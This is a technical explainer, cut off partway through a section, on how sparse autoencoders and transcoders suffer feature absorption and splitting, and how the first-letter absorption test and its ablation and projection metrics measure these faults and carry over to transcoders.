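# Feature absorption and splitting in transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

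## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the two faults being measured

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers attach to a language model to read its internal activity. The model's neurons are hard to read because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Both tools replace the neurons with a much longer list of units, called latents, only a few of which fire on any given word. Researchers hope each latent will stand for one thing a person can name, such as Polish surnames or words that begin with S.

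That hope fails in at least two known ways. In absorption, a latent that seems to stand for a general concept doesn't fire on some cases it should cover, because a more specific latent fires there and represents the general concept along with its own. In splitting, one concept is spread over several narrower latents. Most of the evidence for both faults comes from SAEs. Much of the work that traces a model's computation from one layer to the next now uses transcoders, so it matters whether they have the same faults, and to the same degree.

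### What the model computes

A language model of the transformer type keeps one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP layer, a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps roughly like this:

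$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{\text{next layer}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

These equations leave out the rescaling that most models apply to the vector before it enters the MLP layer. The running vector is called the residual stream. At layer 10 it still contains whatever layer 2 added to it, whereas the output of the layer-10 MLP contains only what that MLP adds. Much of the difficulty in comparing SAEs with transcoders comes from this difference.

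The rest also depends on the idea that models represent concepts as directions. On this view, a model holds the information "starts with S" when its vector contains some amount of one particular direction. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a model can represent far more concepts by letting their directions overlap a little, provided that few concepts are active at once. An activation would then be a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and someone who recovered the list could say what the model was representing. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature" for the idealised concept inside the model and "latent" for the SAE unit that may or may not match it. The distinction is useful because absorption is a mismatch between the two.

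### What each network reads and what it must reproduce

An SAE takes in an activation vector $a$ and tries to give the same vector back:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is that latent's encoder direction, which determines when it fires and how strongly. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The function $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or something similar. The vector $z$ is far longer than $a$. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, includes some with about 16,000 latents and others with about 65,000, and the Qwen-3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have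 163,840.

A network with that many units could copy its input without finding anything of interest, so training has to force most latents to zero. One way is to add a penalty on the total activation, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ increases sparsity but worsens reconstruction. The other common way to enforce sparsity is TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, leaving reconstruction error as the only loss. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. TopK fixes L0 at $k$, while under an L1 penalty it is a result of training.

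A transcoder has the same two matrices and the same sparsity. As Dunefsky and colleagues put it, the two differ only in their training objective. Write $x$ for the input of an MLP layer, $y = \text{MLP}(x)$ for its output and $r$ for the residual stream at some depth. In the TopK form the four networks that matter here look like this:

| Network | Where it attaches | Reads | Must reproduce | Its output |
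|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE | one point in the residual stream | $r$ | $r$ | $W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,r + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| MLP-output SAE | the output of one MLP layer | $y$ | $y$ | $W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Transcoder | across one MLP layer, from input to output | $x$ | $y$ | $W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
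| Skip transcoder | across one MLP layer, from input to output | $x$ | $y$ | $W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$ |

In every row the loss is the squared distance between the last column and the vector the network must reproduce.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduces the skip transcoder, which adds a matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ to address a limit of ordinary transcoders. While the set of active latents stays fixed, small changes to the input can change an ordinary transcoder's output along at most $k$ directions, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128 in the paper's runs. The output of the MLP layer it stands in for can change along many more. $W_{\text{skip}}$ supplies a full linear map from input to output, so the latents only have to explain the remainder. Training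 starts with $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and the bias at the average MLP output, so the network initially outputs a constant.

The networks in the table are all called "sparse dictionaries", but they perform three different tasks. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the sum of everything the model has written to the residual stream so far. An MLP-output SAE reconstructs one MLP layer's output from that output itself, while a transcoder predicts the same output from the layer's input. Reconstruction errors are directly comparable between an MLP-output SAE and a transcoder because both have the same target vector, and *DifFRACT* (2026) relies on this to compare the two on an image-generating model. A residual-stream SAE's error is measured against a different vector. An SAE's encoder and decoder directions also lie in the same space, whereas a transcoder's encoder directions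 lie in the space of MLP inputs and its decoder directions in the space of MLP outputs.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, present evidence that the choice of input affects which latents a network learns, even when the target is the same. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories and built its MLP layers so that only 8 of 8,192 neurons could be active on a token. In such a model, the true directions that the layer writes are known. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these layers, each with 8,192 latents and $k = 8$, and looked for the closest decoder direction to each true one. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The SAE did worse even though its task seemed easier, since its input was also its target and the layer's outputs were the kind of sparse sum that an SAE assumes.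 The transcoder may have benefited from sharing its form with the layer it imitated, but the gap persisted when they changed $k$ to 4 or 16 and when they tried other sparsity schemes. The model is tiny and the experiment did not measure absorption, but the result is a good reason not to assume that findings about an SAE's latents also apply to a transcoder's.

### Absorption and splitting

Absorption requires a hierarchy between two features, in which the child cannot be present without the parent. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, so "short" is the child and "starts with S" is the parent. The parent is also active on many other tokens.

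Chanin and colleagues found the fault in a Gemma Scope SAE on the residual stream at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". It fires on most such tokens and reaches an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines how often a detector is right when it fires with the share of true cases it catches). It does not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

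On the word "short", latent 1085 supplies the information about the first letter. To find the model's own "starts with S" direction, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does elsewhere, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching latent 1085 off sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. This effect disappeared when they removed the S component from the latent before switching it off.

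In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent carries the general latent's direction there. Someone who labelled latent 6510 from its strongest examples would write "starts with S", and those examples would not show that the latent fails to fire on "short".

Splitting looks similar on paper and is usually much less of a nuisance. One latent holds a concept in a small dictionary, and in a larger one several recognisable latents divide it among themselves. The example in Chanin and colleagues is the letter L. In a layer-0 Gemma Scope SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital, such as "LIFT" and "Louise". (They found this pair inside a single SAE, without a smaller dictionary for comparison. The sign they went by was that the two latents together identify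 the letter much better than either does alone.)

The boundary between these two latents is simple enough to state in one sentence. If one does not fire on an L token, the other should, so the two together can serve as a "starts with L" feature. For some purposes, the finer pair is even preferable to a single latent.

With absorption, no single sentence can describe when the latent fires, because the exceptions to "starts with S" depend on which S words have latents of their own, and that varies with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. Repairing latent 6510 would require finding every latent that fires in its place, and none of them looks like a letter latent. First letters are an easy case because the right answer is known for every token. If a latent seemed to track deceptive behaviour, there would be no such answers to check it against, and its failure to fire on a given text would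 be weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. Absorption also complicates circuit analysis, because an account of how the model uses the first letter would have to include many word latents as well as the obvious letter latent.

Chanin and colleagues classify absorption as a bad form of splitting. It is better to measure the two separately, because a dictionary can split features extensively and lose almost nothing.

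Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use "absorption" for a different measure, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They match each transcoder latent to the MLP neuron whose input direction is closest to the latent's encoder, then measure how often that neuron is among the 128 most active when the latent fires. A high score means that the latent tracks its neuron well, and a TopK transcoder with $k = 32$ at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scores 0.64. This score doesn't measure how often a general latent fails to fire when it should, so it shouldn't be compared with an SAE's absorption rate.

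### The four-feature experiment

The true features of a real model are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether absorption comes from the SAE or from the model. Chanin and colleagues therefore built a toy case with four features they chose themselves, each a unit-length direction in a 50-dimensional space and perpendicular to the others. Feature 0 is present with probability 0.25, and features 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.05 each. Every training input is the sum of the features present, each at strength 1. They trained an SAE on 100 million such inputs, using four latents and an L1 penalty.

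When the four features occur independently, the SAE recovers all of them, learning one latent per feature with the right encoder and decoder.

They then changed one thing. Feature 1 could now appear only when feature 0 was present, while its overall rate stayed at 0.05. The SAE learned this instead:

| Latent | Fires when | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
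| 1 | feature 1 is present | feature 0 + feature 1 |
| 2 | feature 3 is present | feature 3 |
| 3 | feature 2 is present | feature 2 |

The last two latents match their features in swapped order because the numbering of latents is arbitrary. Features 2 and 3, which belong to no hierarchy, are recovered cleanly. Latent 0 still writes exactly the right direction, but it fails to activate when feature 1 is also present, which is a fifth of the times feature 0 appears.

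This happens when latent 0 has the encoder $f_0 - f_1$. Given $f_0$ alone, it computes $1$ and fires. Given $f_0 + f_1$, it computes $1 - 1 = 0$ and stays off, while latent 1 fires and writes $f_0 + f_1$. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so reconstruction error cannot reveal that latent 0 misses $f_0$ when $f_1$ is also present. This solution is also sparser, because it fires one latent on $f_0 + f_1$, while a solution in which each latent tracks one feature fires two.

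An appendix to the same paper turns this into a short proof. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and give the parent latent the encoder $f_0 - \delta f_1$ and the child latent the decoder $f_1 + \delta f_0$. Reconstruction is exact for every value of $\delta$. The expected L1 cost of the two latents is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{parent alone}}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so long as the two features ever occur together. With the toy experiment's probabilities it goes from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof leaves the length of the decoder vectors free. If training kept each of them at length one, the child latent would have to fire at about 1.41 rather than 1 to write both features, and the saving would be smaller, though still a saving. The proof also compares solutions within one family of weights only. It gives a reason for an SAE to drift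 towards absorption, and the experiment is what confirms that a trained one does.

In some variations on the toy case, the parent latent can still fire, but more weakly, when both features are present. In one, the strength of feature 0 varies a little from input to input. The absorbing latent writes the two features in a fixed ratio and cannot follow this variation, so the parent latent fires to correct the difference. With both features at strength 1, it fires at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 is alone. If feature 0 drops to 0.75 while the other stays at 1, it turns off entirely. In another variation, the child appears without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent fires at 0.67 when both are present. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. A test that counts only cases where the parent latent is completely off will miss some of it.

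The last variation drops the L1 penalty, because the transcoders of Paulo and colleagues use TopK and don't have one. This SAE uses BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch rather than for each input. There are twelve features, the parent is present with probability 0.4, the child is present in 60% of those cases, and $k$ is 2. Absorption clearly appears again. The fixed limit rewards it differently than the L1 penalty does, because a latent that represents two features leaves room for one more latent elsewhere, which improves the reconstruction.

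### Which comparison

Transcoders and skip transcoders work under the same sparsity constraints as SAEs, so there is some reason to expect them to show these faults as much as SAEs do. Paulo and colleagues tested both for absorption and say that transcoders can exhibit it "just as much as SAEs", but that their results are noisy.

The answer may well depend on which SAEs the transcoder is compared with. Nearly everything above about absorption in real models comes from SAEs trained on the residual stream. Comparing a transcoder with one of those changes both the input and the target, and a difference in absorption could come from either. An SAE trained on MLP outputs has the same target as the transcoder but a different input, so it isolates the effect of training on input-output pairs. Paulo and colleagues chose it as their baseline. Dunefsky and colleagues also used MLP-output SAEs to compare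 sparsity and accuracy. To compare interpretability, they used an SAE trained on MLP inputs, reasoning that a latent's encoder alone determines when it fires, and that a transcoder's encoder reads the MLP input. Neither choice is obviously right for studying absorption, which involves both the encoder and the decoder, because a parent latent fails to fire and a child latent writes the parent's direction.

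Comparing transcoders with residual-stream SAEs is still useful to someone choosing between them, even though the comparison would not show what causes any difference. Many practitioners would otherwise use a residual-stream SAE, and Paulo and colleagues recommend that people who plan to train several dictionaries on a model train transcoders instead. They also point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder", whose output is the residual stream after the MLP layer has written to it.

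## The first-letter absorption test, step by step

Nearly all published absorption rates come from one spelling test, which Chanin and colleagues designed for SAEs on the residual stream. A researcher gives a language model a token, asks which letter it begins with, and checks whether the SAE latents that normally signal that letter fire on the token. The two scoring rules in use, the ablation metric and the projection metric, start with the same steps but define an absorbed token differently.

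### Prompts and probes

The test uses tokens from the model's vocabulary that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. Each token appears in a prompt after some solved examples, as in "mirth has the first letter: M dog has the first letter:", which the model should continue with D. Gemma 2 2B, the model used in most of these experiments, does this well for both short and long tokens, although it spells out whole words less accurately as they get longer.

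The researcher records the residual stream at the position of the word, here "dog". The model outputs the answer several tokens later, after the colon, and this gap causes problems for the ablation metric.

The researcher then uses the recorded activations from 80% of the tokens to train a linear probe for each letter by logistic regression, and computes all results on the other 20%. A token can count against the SAE only if the probe detects its letter, because an SAE can't be expected to find a letter that a probe can't find in the same activation. The probe's weights also give a direction for the letter, which both metrics use to measure how much of the concept a latent contributes.

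The first-letter test depends on the model representing spelling clearly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include a version of it in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs. They found quite different absorption patterns in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and suspect that it represents concepts like spelling more weakly.

### Choosing the main latents

The next step is to find the latents that are supposed to detect each letter. Chanin and colleagues use k-sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can do with only $k$ latents. They first fit a probe to all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights. Then they fit an ordinary probe to those $k$ latents and record its F1 score.

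Chanin and colleagues start with $k = 1$, which gives the first main latent for the letter. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ raises F1 by more than 0.03, the extra latent joins the main group. They also use this jump in F1 to measure splitting. L has separate lowercase and capital latents. The second latent adds about 0.08 and each later one adds less than 0.01, so L gets two main latents. If the test allowed only one, it would count every capitalised L word as a failure of the lowercase latent. Chanin and colleagues tried values of $k$ up to 15, and SAEBench stops at 10.

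Choosing the top latent by how closely its encoder direction matches the probe gives nearly the same results as sparse probing with $k = 1$. For most letters, one or two latents stand out clearly from the rest.

No Gemma Scope SAE has a first-letter latent that classifies as well as the probe. To measure how much of this shortfall is due to absorption, the researchers collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent for the letter stays at zero. In some of these cases the SAE may not represent the letter at all, whereas in absorption another latent represents it in place of the main ones.

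### The ablation metric

Chanin and colleagues wanted to be certain that the model really uses the substitute latent, so they test for it by ablation. To ablate a latent is to set its activation to zero and see what changes. They measure the change with a score for how strongly the model prefers the correct letter:

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

Here $g_l$ is the model's logit (its raw next-token score) for letter $l$, and $y$ is the correct letter. For "dog", $m$ is the logit of D minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

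They insert the SAE into the model at the position of the word and add its reconstruction error back in, so that the model's output is the same as before. The effect of latent $i$ is then the drop in $m$ when that latent alone goes to zero:

$$E_i = m - m_{\,z_i = 0}$$

They estimate these drops with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient of $m$ along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. This avoids rerunning the model for each latent.

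A missed token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

- its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025;
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up.

The absorption rate for a letter is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of test tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

where the denominator counts only tokens that do begin with the letter. If a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, the researchers test a random 200 and estimate the total from those. A rate of 0.05 therefore means that, on 5% of the tokens whose letter the probe can read, the main latents are silent and a single substitute drives the model's answer.

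Chanin and colleagues chose these thresholds by looking at examples, and they argue that the exact values matter little. They expect any effect threshold between 0.5 and 3.0 to work just as well, and nearly any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05. The cosine condition is very loose, since Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. This condition saves time by discarding latents unrelated to the letter, but the real evidence comes from the ablation.

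They also tried a version of $m$ that subtracts the highest logit among the wrong letters instead of the average. The curves had almost the same shape, and using the average gave slightly lower absorption rates.

### The case of "short"

The token for "short" with a space before it, which the paper writes as `_short`, shows how a latent that hardly resembles a letter detector can pass this test. What a latent contributes to the letter's direction is its activation multiplied by its cosine with the probe (taking decoder directions to have length one). If latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent, usually fires at strength 1, its contribution (left) roughly matches that of latent 1085, the "short" latent, on this token (right):

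$$1 \times 0.6 = 0.6 \qquad\qquad 5 \times 0.12 = 0.6$$

Anyone who searched the dictionary for S latents by cosine alone would probably pass over latent 1085, since 0.12 looks negligible next to 0.6.

On `_short`, the probe detects the S but latent 6510 stays off, so the token is on the list of misses. Ablating latent 1085 lowers $m$ by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent is well below 0.5. The gap between the largest and next-largest effects is therefore above 5.5, and the test requires only 1.0. The cosine of 0.12 is also well above the 0.025 threshold, so `_short` counts as an absorbed token.

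### Late layers and missed cases

The ablation metric stops working around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. At about that point, attention copies the first-letter information from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. From then on, changing the activation at "dog" has almost no effect on the output. Every $E_i$ is then close to zero, so the metric would show no absorption in any SAE, even if absorption were present. Chanin and colleagues therefore use the metric only on layers 0 to 17. They expect that absorption continues in the later layers.

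They consider their rate an underestimate even in the earlier layers. If two latents share the missing direction, neither may lead by 1.0, and then the token doesn't count. A token also doesn't count if the main latent fires faintly, as it did in some of their toy experiments. They accepted this because they set out to prove that absorption happens in real models, and a few clear cases are better evidence of that than many doubtful ones.

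Comparing dictionaries usually requires measuring every degree of absorption at every layer. It may also take hundreds of runs, which are slow with ablation. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues suggested three changes: replacing ablation with a calculation of how much of the probe direction each latent supplies, letting several latents share the absorption, and allowing the main latents to fire weakly. SAEBench adopted all three, and Chanin worked on its version.

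### The projection metric

SAEBench keeps the prompts, the probes, the 80/20 split and the choice of main latents. It then does arithmetic on the activations and leaves the model's answer out of it. Write $r$ for the residual stream at the word, $p$ for the probe direction scaled to length one, $z_i$ for the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its decoder direction, also of length one. The amount of the letter's direction that latent $i$ supplies is $z_i\, d_i \cdot p$. Three totals matter:

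$$R = r \cdot p, \qquad M = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{absorbing}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p$$

$R$ is how much of the direction the model's activation contains, $M$ is how much the main latents supply, and $A$ is how much the absorbing latents supply. A latent can count as absorbing only if it isn't a main latent, its contribution is positive, and its cosine with the probe is at least $\tau_{\text{ps}}$. If more than $A_{\max}$ latents qualify, the metric keeps only the $A_{\max}$ largest contributors.

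A token gets a score above zero only if the probe classifies it correctly, $M < R$ and $A/R \geq \tau_{\text{pa}}$. The score is then

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

and the result for an SAE is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, with every other token among them scoring zero.

The definition has three adjustable limits, but the published settings switch them all off. The contrast with the beta version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) described in an earlier post, also titled *SAEBench*, is considerable:

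| | Beta, December 2024 | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main latents | must fail to identify the letter | may fire, if they supply less than $R$ |
| Lowest cosine with the probe ($\tau_{\text{ps}}$) | 0.025 | −1, which every latent meets |
| Smallest share of the direction ($\tau_{\text{pa}}$) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Number of absorbing latents ($A_{\max}$) | one | up to the whole dictionary |

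Scores from the two versions shouldn't go into the same chart. Karvonen and colleagues loosened the rule because manual inspection had revealed cases that the older rule missed. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved a main latent that fired weakly, several latents jointly absorbing the feature, or both.

The projection metric works at any layer and takes fairly little compute. On one NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, it took 26 minutes for each SAE with about 16,000 latents, after a one-time setup of 33 minutes.

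For each SAE, SAEBench outputs the average of the fraction above, called the "mean absorption fraction", and a stricter "full absorption" score. "The absorption score" usually refers to the fraction, as it does in Karvonen and colleagues' paper and in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A few papers give both, including *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which plots them separately for GPT-2.

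The choice can change the number a good deal. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, has result files for a set of Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs learn concepts at several levels of generality at once. At layer 0 the fraction is 0.226 and the full absorption score is 0.133. At layer 19, where ablation no longer works, they are 0.176 and 0.152. The settings in these files also require a probe F1 of at least 0.6, which keeps letters with a poor probe out of the average. In their published charts, Karvonen and colleagues plot 1 minus the score, so that higher is better, as in their other tests.

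### How the metrics treat the same token

A few cases show how far apart the two rules can be. The values in the last column follow from the formula, taking $R$ as 1:

| On the token | Ablation metric | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| The main latent is silent and one specific latent supplies the direction, as on `_short` | absorbed | 1 |
| The main latent supplies 0.22 and one specific latent supplies 0.78 | not absorbed | 0.78 |
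| The main latent is silent and two latents supply half each, with equal effects | not absorbed | 1 |
| The main latent supplies 0.90 and many unrelated latents supply 0.10 between them | not absorbed | 0.10 |
| The main latent is silent and the other latents supply only 0.05 in total | not absorbed | 1 |

The 0.22 in the second row comes from the weakly firing parent latent in the four-feature experiment. Most people would call that absorption, but the ablation metric misses it. The third row is a similar case. The projection metric improves on the ablation metric for both kinds of token.

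The fourth row is harder to defend because latents for unrelated concepts overlap slightly with the letter's direction by chance, and the score adds their positive contributions without subtracting the negative ones. The score can therefore be above zero with no absorption. The effect seems small in at least some SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE at layer 12 has an average fraction of only 0.052 in its result file on Hugging Face, and that figure includes any chance overlap.

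The last row seems to me the most serious problem with the published settings.

When $M$ is zero, the score is $A/A = 1$, however small $A$ is. A token on which the SAE has lost the letter therefore gets the same score as one on which another latent carries it in full. The beta's requirement of a 0.4 share would have excluded the first kind of token.

Some real SAEs have no real letter latent, which can make their absorption scores misleading. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies a probe-based absorption criterion to SAEs of several widths and sparsities. In its sparsest ReLU SAEs, those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fire on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent absorbs the ones they miss. A criterion that looks for an absorber gives these SAEs a low rate, which could be mistaken for a good result.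 The published projection formula, however, gives a score of 1 to any missed token on which some other latent happens to point slightly in the letter's direction. *HiPACE* (2026) similarly separates the question of whether a dictionary contains a latent aligned with the parent concept from the question of whether a latent skips some cases it should cover. It places the metric of Chanin and colleagues under the second question. It would help to report the main latents' recall, meaning the share of a letter's tokens on which they fire, beside any absorption rate.

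Karvonen and colleagues met a version of the same problem. In their beta results, ReLU SAEs seemed to absorb less than other types. After the team improved its training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all, and Karvonen and colleagues came to believe that the earlier result reflected a large number of dead latents, which never fire on anything. (The scoring rule in the published paper is also looser than the beta's, so the training method may not account for the whole reversal.)

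### Sparsity

L0 has a strong effect on absorption in SAEs. Chanin and colleagues found that across the Gemma Scope SAEs in layers 0 to 17, the absorption rate rises as L0 falls and is higher in wider dictionaries. They saw no clear pattern by layer. Karvonen and colleagues found the same relation with L0 using the projection metric, so it doesn't depend on the scoring rule. The relation also fits the toy experiments, in which absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active latent, since this reduction matters more when the SAE can use fewer latents per token.

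In an independent check of the two metrics published in 2026, Jakub Dvořák reports a mean first-letter absorption rate of 0.032 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The rate was 0.127 at an L0 of 22 and 0.010 at an L0 of 445. His rates are about a third of those in SAEBench for a comparable type of SAE. He puts this down to better training of the Gemma Scope SAEs, though a difference in what each rate counts could also contribute.

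Raising L0 does not solve the problem, because the letter latents then fire on more of the tokens that begin with their letter but also on more tokens that don't. Chanin and colleagues found the best balance, measured by F1, at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. The best L0 also varies by letter, and rare letters such as Z do best at the lowest L0 available.

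Comparing absorption in two dictionaries is therefore weak evidence about their design unless their L0 values match. A dictionary with an L0 of 100 would probably score better on absorption than one with an L0 of 30, whatever their other differences. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several dictionaries of each kind, with L0 values between 20 and 200, and comparing the whole curves. This also gives some protection against noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench's quality metrics, recommends that researchers stop using two of them, neither of which measures absorption. The other metrics it tested varied more between random seeds on the same SAE than the field assumes.

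### A check on capitalised words

Both metrics were developed on spelling tasks, and a rule that works for first letters may not work for other concepts. Dvořák tested this in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026), using the property "is capitalised". He worked alone and posted the unreviewed project on his own blog, whereas Chanin and colleagues presented their paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Dvořák's project deserves attention mainly because he ran both metrics on the same property, which he says nobody had done outside spelling.

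The results differed:

| Property: "is capitalised" | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, one dominant latent | not specified for this figure | 0.12 of 130 tokens |
| The same, with a random direction in place of the concept | not specified for this figure | 0.03 |
| Ablation | Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 727 tokens |
| Ablation | Gemma 2 9B | 0 of 273 tokens |

The projection figures correspond to about 16 and 4 tokens. Their 95% confidence intervals, 0.077 to 0.191 and 0.014 to 0.081, just overlap, so the signal is weak however it is interpreted. The same count gave 0.53 on spelling.

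Dvořák tried to rule out mundane explanations for the zeros. The larger model can do the task, with an accuracy of 0.91. The ablation metric works at the layer he used, since it gave 0.045 there for spelling. He then made the spelling task harder until the model's accuracy fell to about 0.9, and he still measured absorption on roughly 2% to 3% of tokens using ablation.

He also found that the ablation rate depends on how well the model performs. As first-letter accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030, while the projection rate stayed near 0.60. This makes ablation rates hard to compare between models of different ability.

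He concludes that the projection metric over-reports on this property, relative to the ablation metric. He suggests this is because an SAE of this size probably spreads a common concept like capitalisation over several latents, so a latent can dominate the projection on some token without the model relying on it. That is plausible, but the ablation metric returns zero whenever several latents jointly drive the model's answer, as he suggests they do here. Chanin and colleagues had already named this as one of the metric's limitations. The zeros therefore show that no single substitute latent drives the model's answer about capitals, but a group of latents still might.

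His projection figure also differs from the score SAEBench publishes. He counts tokens on which a single latent outside the main group dominates by a ratio of 3, whereas the published score is a fraction to which any number of latents can contribute. The 0.12 is therefore not an SAEBench score, and the published fraction might be higher or lower on capitalised words.

Dvořák acknowledges other limits. All the effects are close to zero. Capitalisation is the only non-spelling property with enough tokens, since words in all capitals and common suffixes gave him only 9 to 33 each. He used one family of models and one type of SAE, and he has no example yet of someone reaching a wrong conclusion about a model by trusting the projection metric.

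## Running the same test on a transcoder

Chanin and colleagues designed the first-letter test for a dictionary that reconstructs the vector it reads. The probe also learns the letter's direction from that vector, so the whole test happens in one space. A transcoder reads the MLP input $x$ and predicts the MLP output $y$, and the letter may be easy to find in one but absent from the other. Interpretability libraries record activations at named places in the model, called hook points. In OpenMOSS's library documentation, *Transcoder (Per-Layer Transcoder)*, an SAE has one hook point and a transcoder has two, one for input and one for output.

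The SAE version of the test will run on a transcoder without an error even if it compares a decoder direction with the wrong probe direction, because $x$, $y$ and the residual stream have the same number of dimensions in most transformers. Anyone adapting the test has to decide again where to train the probe, how to pick the main latents and which probe direction to project the decoders onto.

### Where to train the probe

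A probe on the MLP input shows whether the letter is available to the layer. The transcoder's encoder directions are in the same space, so the probe helps explain when latents fire. But the layer's output may omit some of the information in its input, and a faithful transcoder should omit it too.

A probe on the MLP output shows whether the layer writes information about the letter. The transcoder is trained to predict this output and an MLP-output SAE is trained to reconstruct it, so one probe can serve both. But if the letter is hard to decode from the MLP output, the probe will be inaccurate and few tokens will qualify for the test.

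The third option is to train the probe on the residual stream after the layer. Karvonen and colleagues use the residual stream activation in the SAEBench formula. Projecting a transcoder's decoder directions onto this probe makes sense because the model adds the MLP output directly to the residual stream. Gemma 2 rescales the output before adding it, so a transcoder trained on the output before that step needs the same rescaling before any projection. But the residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers added. A token's first letter follows from its identity, which the model has from the start, so most of what the probe detects may have nothing to do with this MLP.

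The output probe and the residual-stream probe can point in opposite directions. Suppose an MLP partly erases the letter S from the residual stream by writing a negative multiple of the S direction. A probe on the MLP output would learn to associate this negative multiple with S. The latents that do the erasing would have negative projections on the residual-stream probe, and SAEBench never counts such latents as absorbing.

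### Which latents count as letter latents

K-sparse probing works on a transcoder unchanged because it uses only the latents' activations. Another method is to pick the latent whose encoder direction is closest to the MLP-input probe, or the one whose decoder direction is closest to the MLP-output probe. The choice of method hardly matters in an SAE, where Chanin and colleagues got nearly the same main latents from encoder directions as from k-sparse probing.

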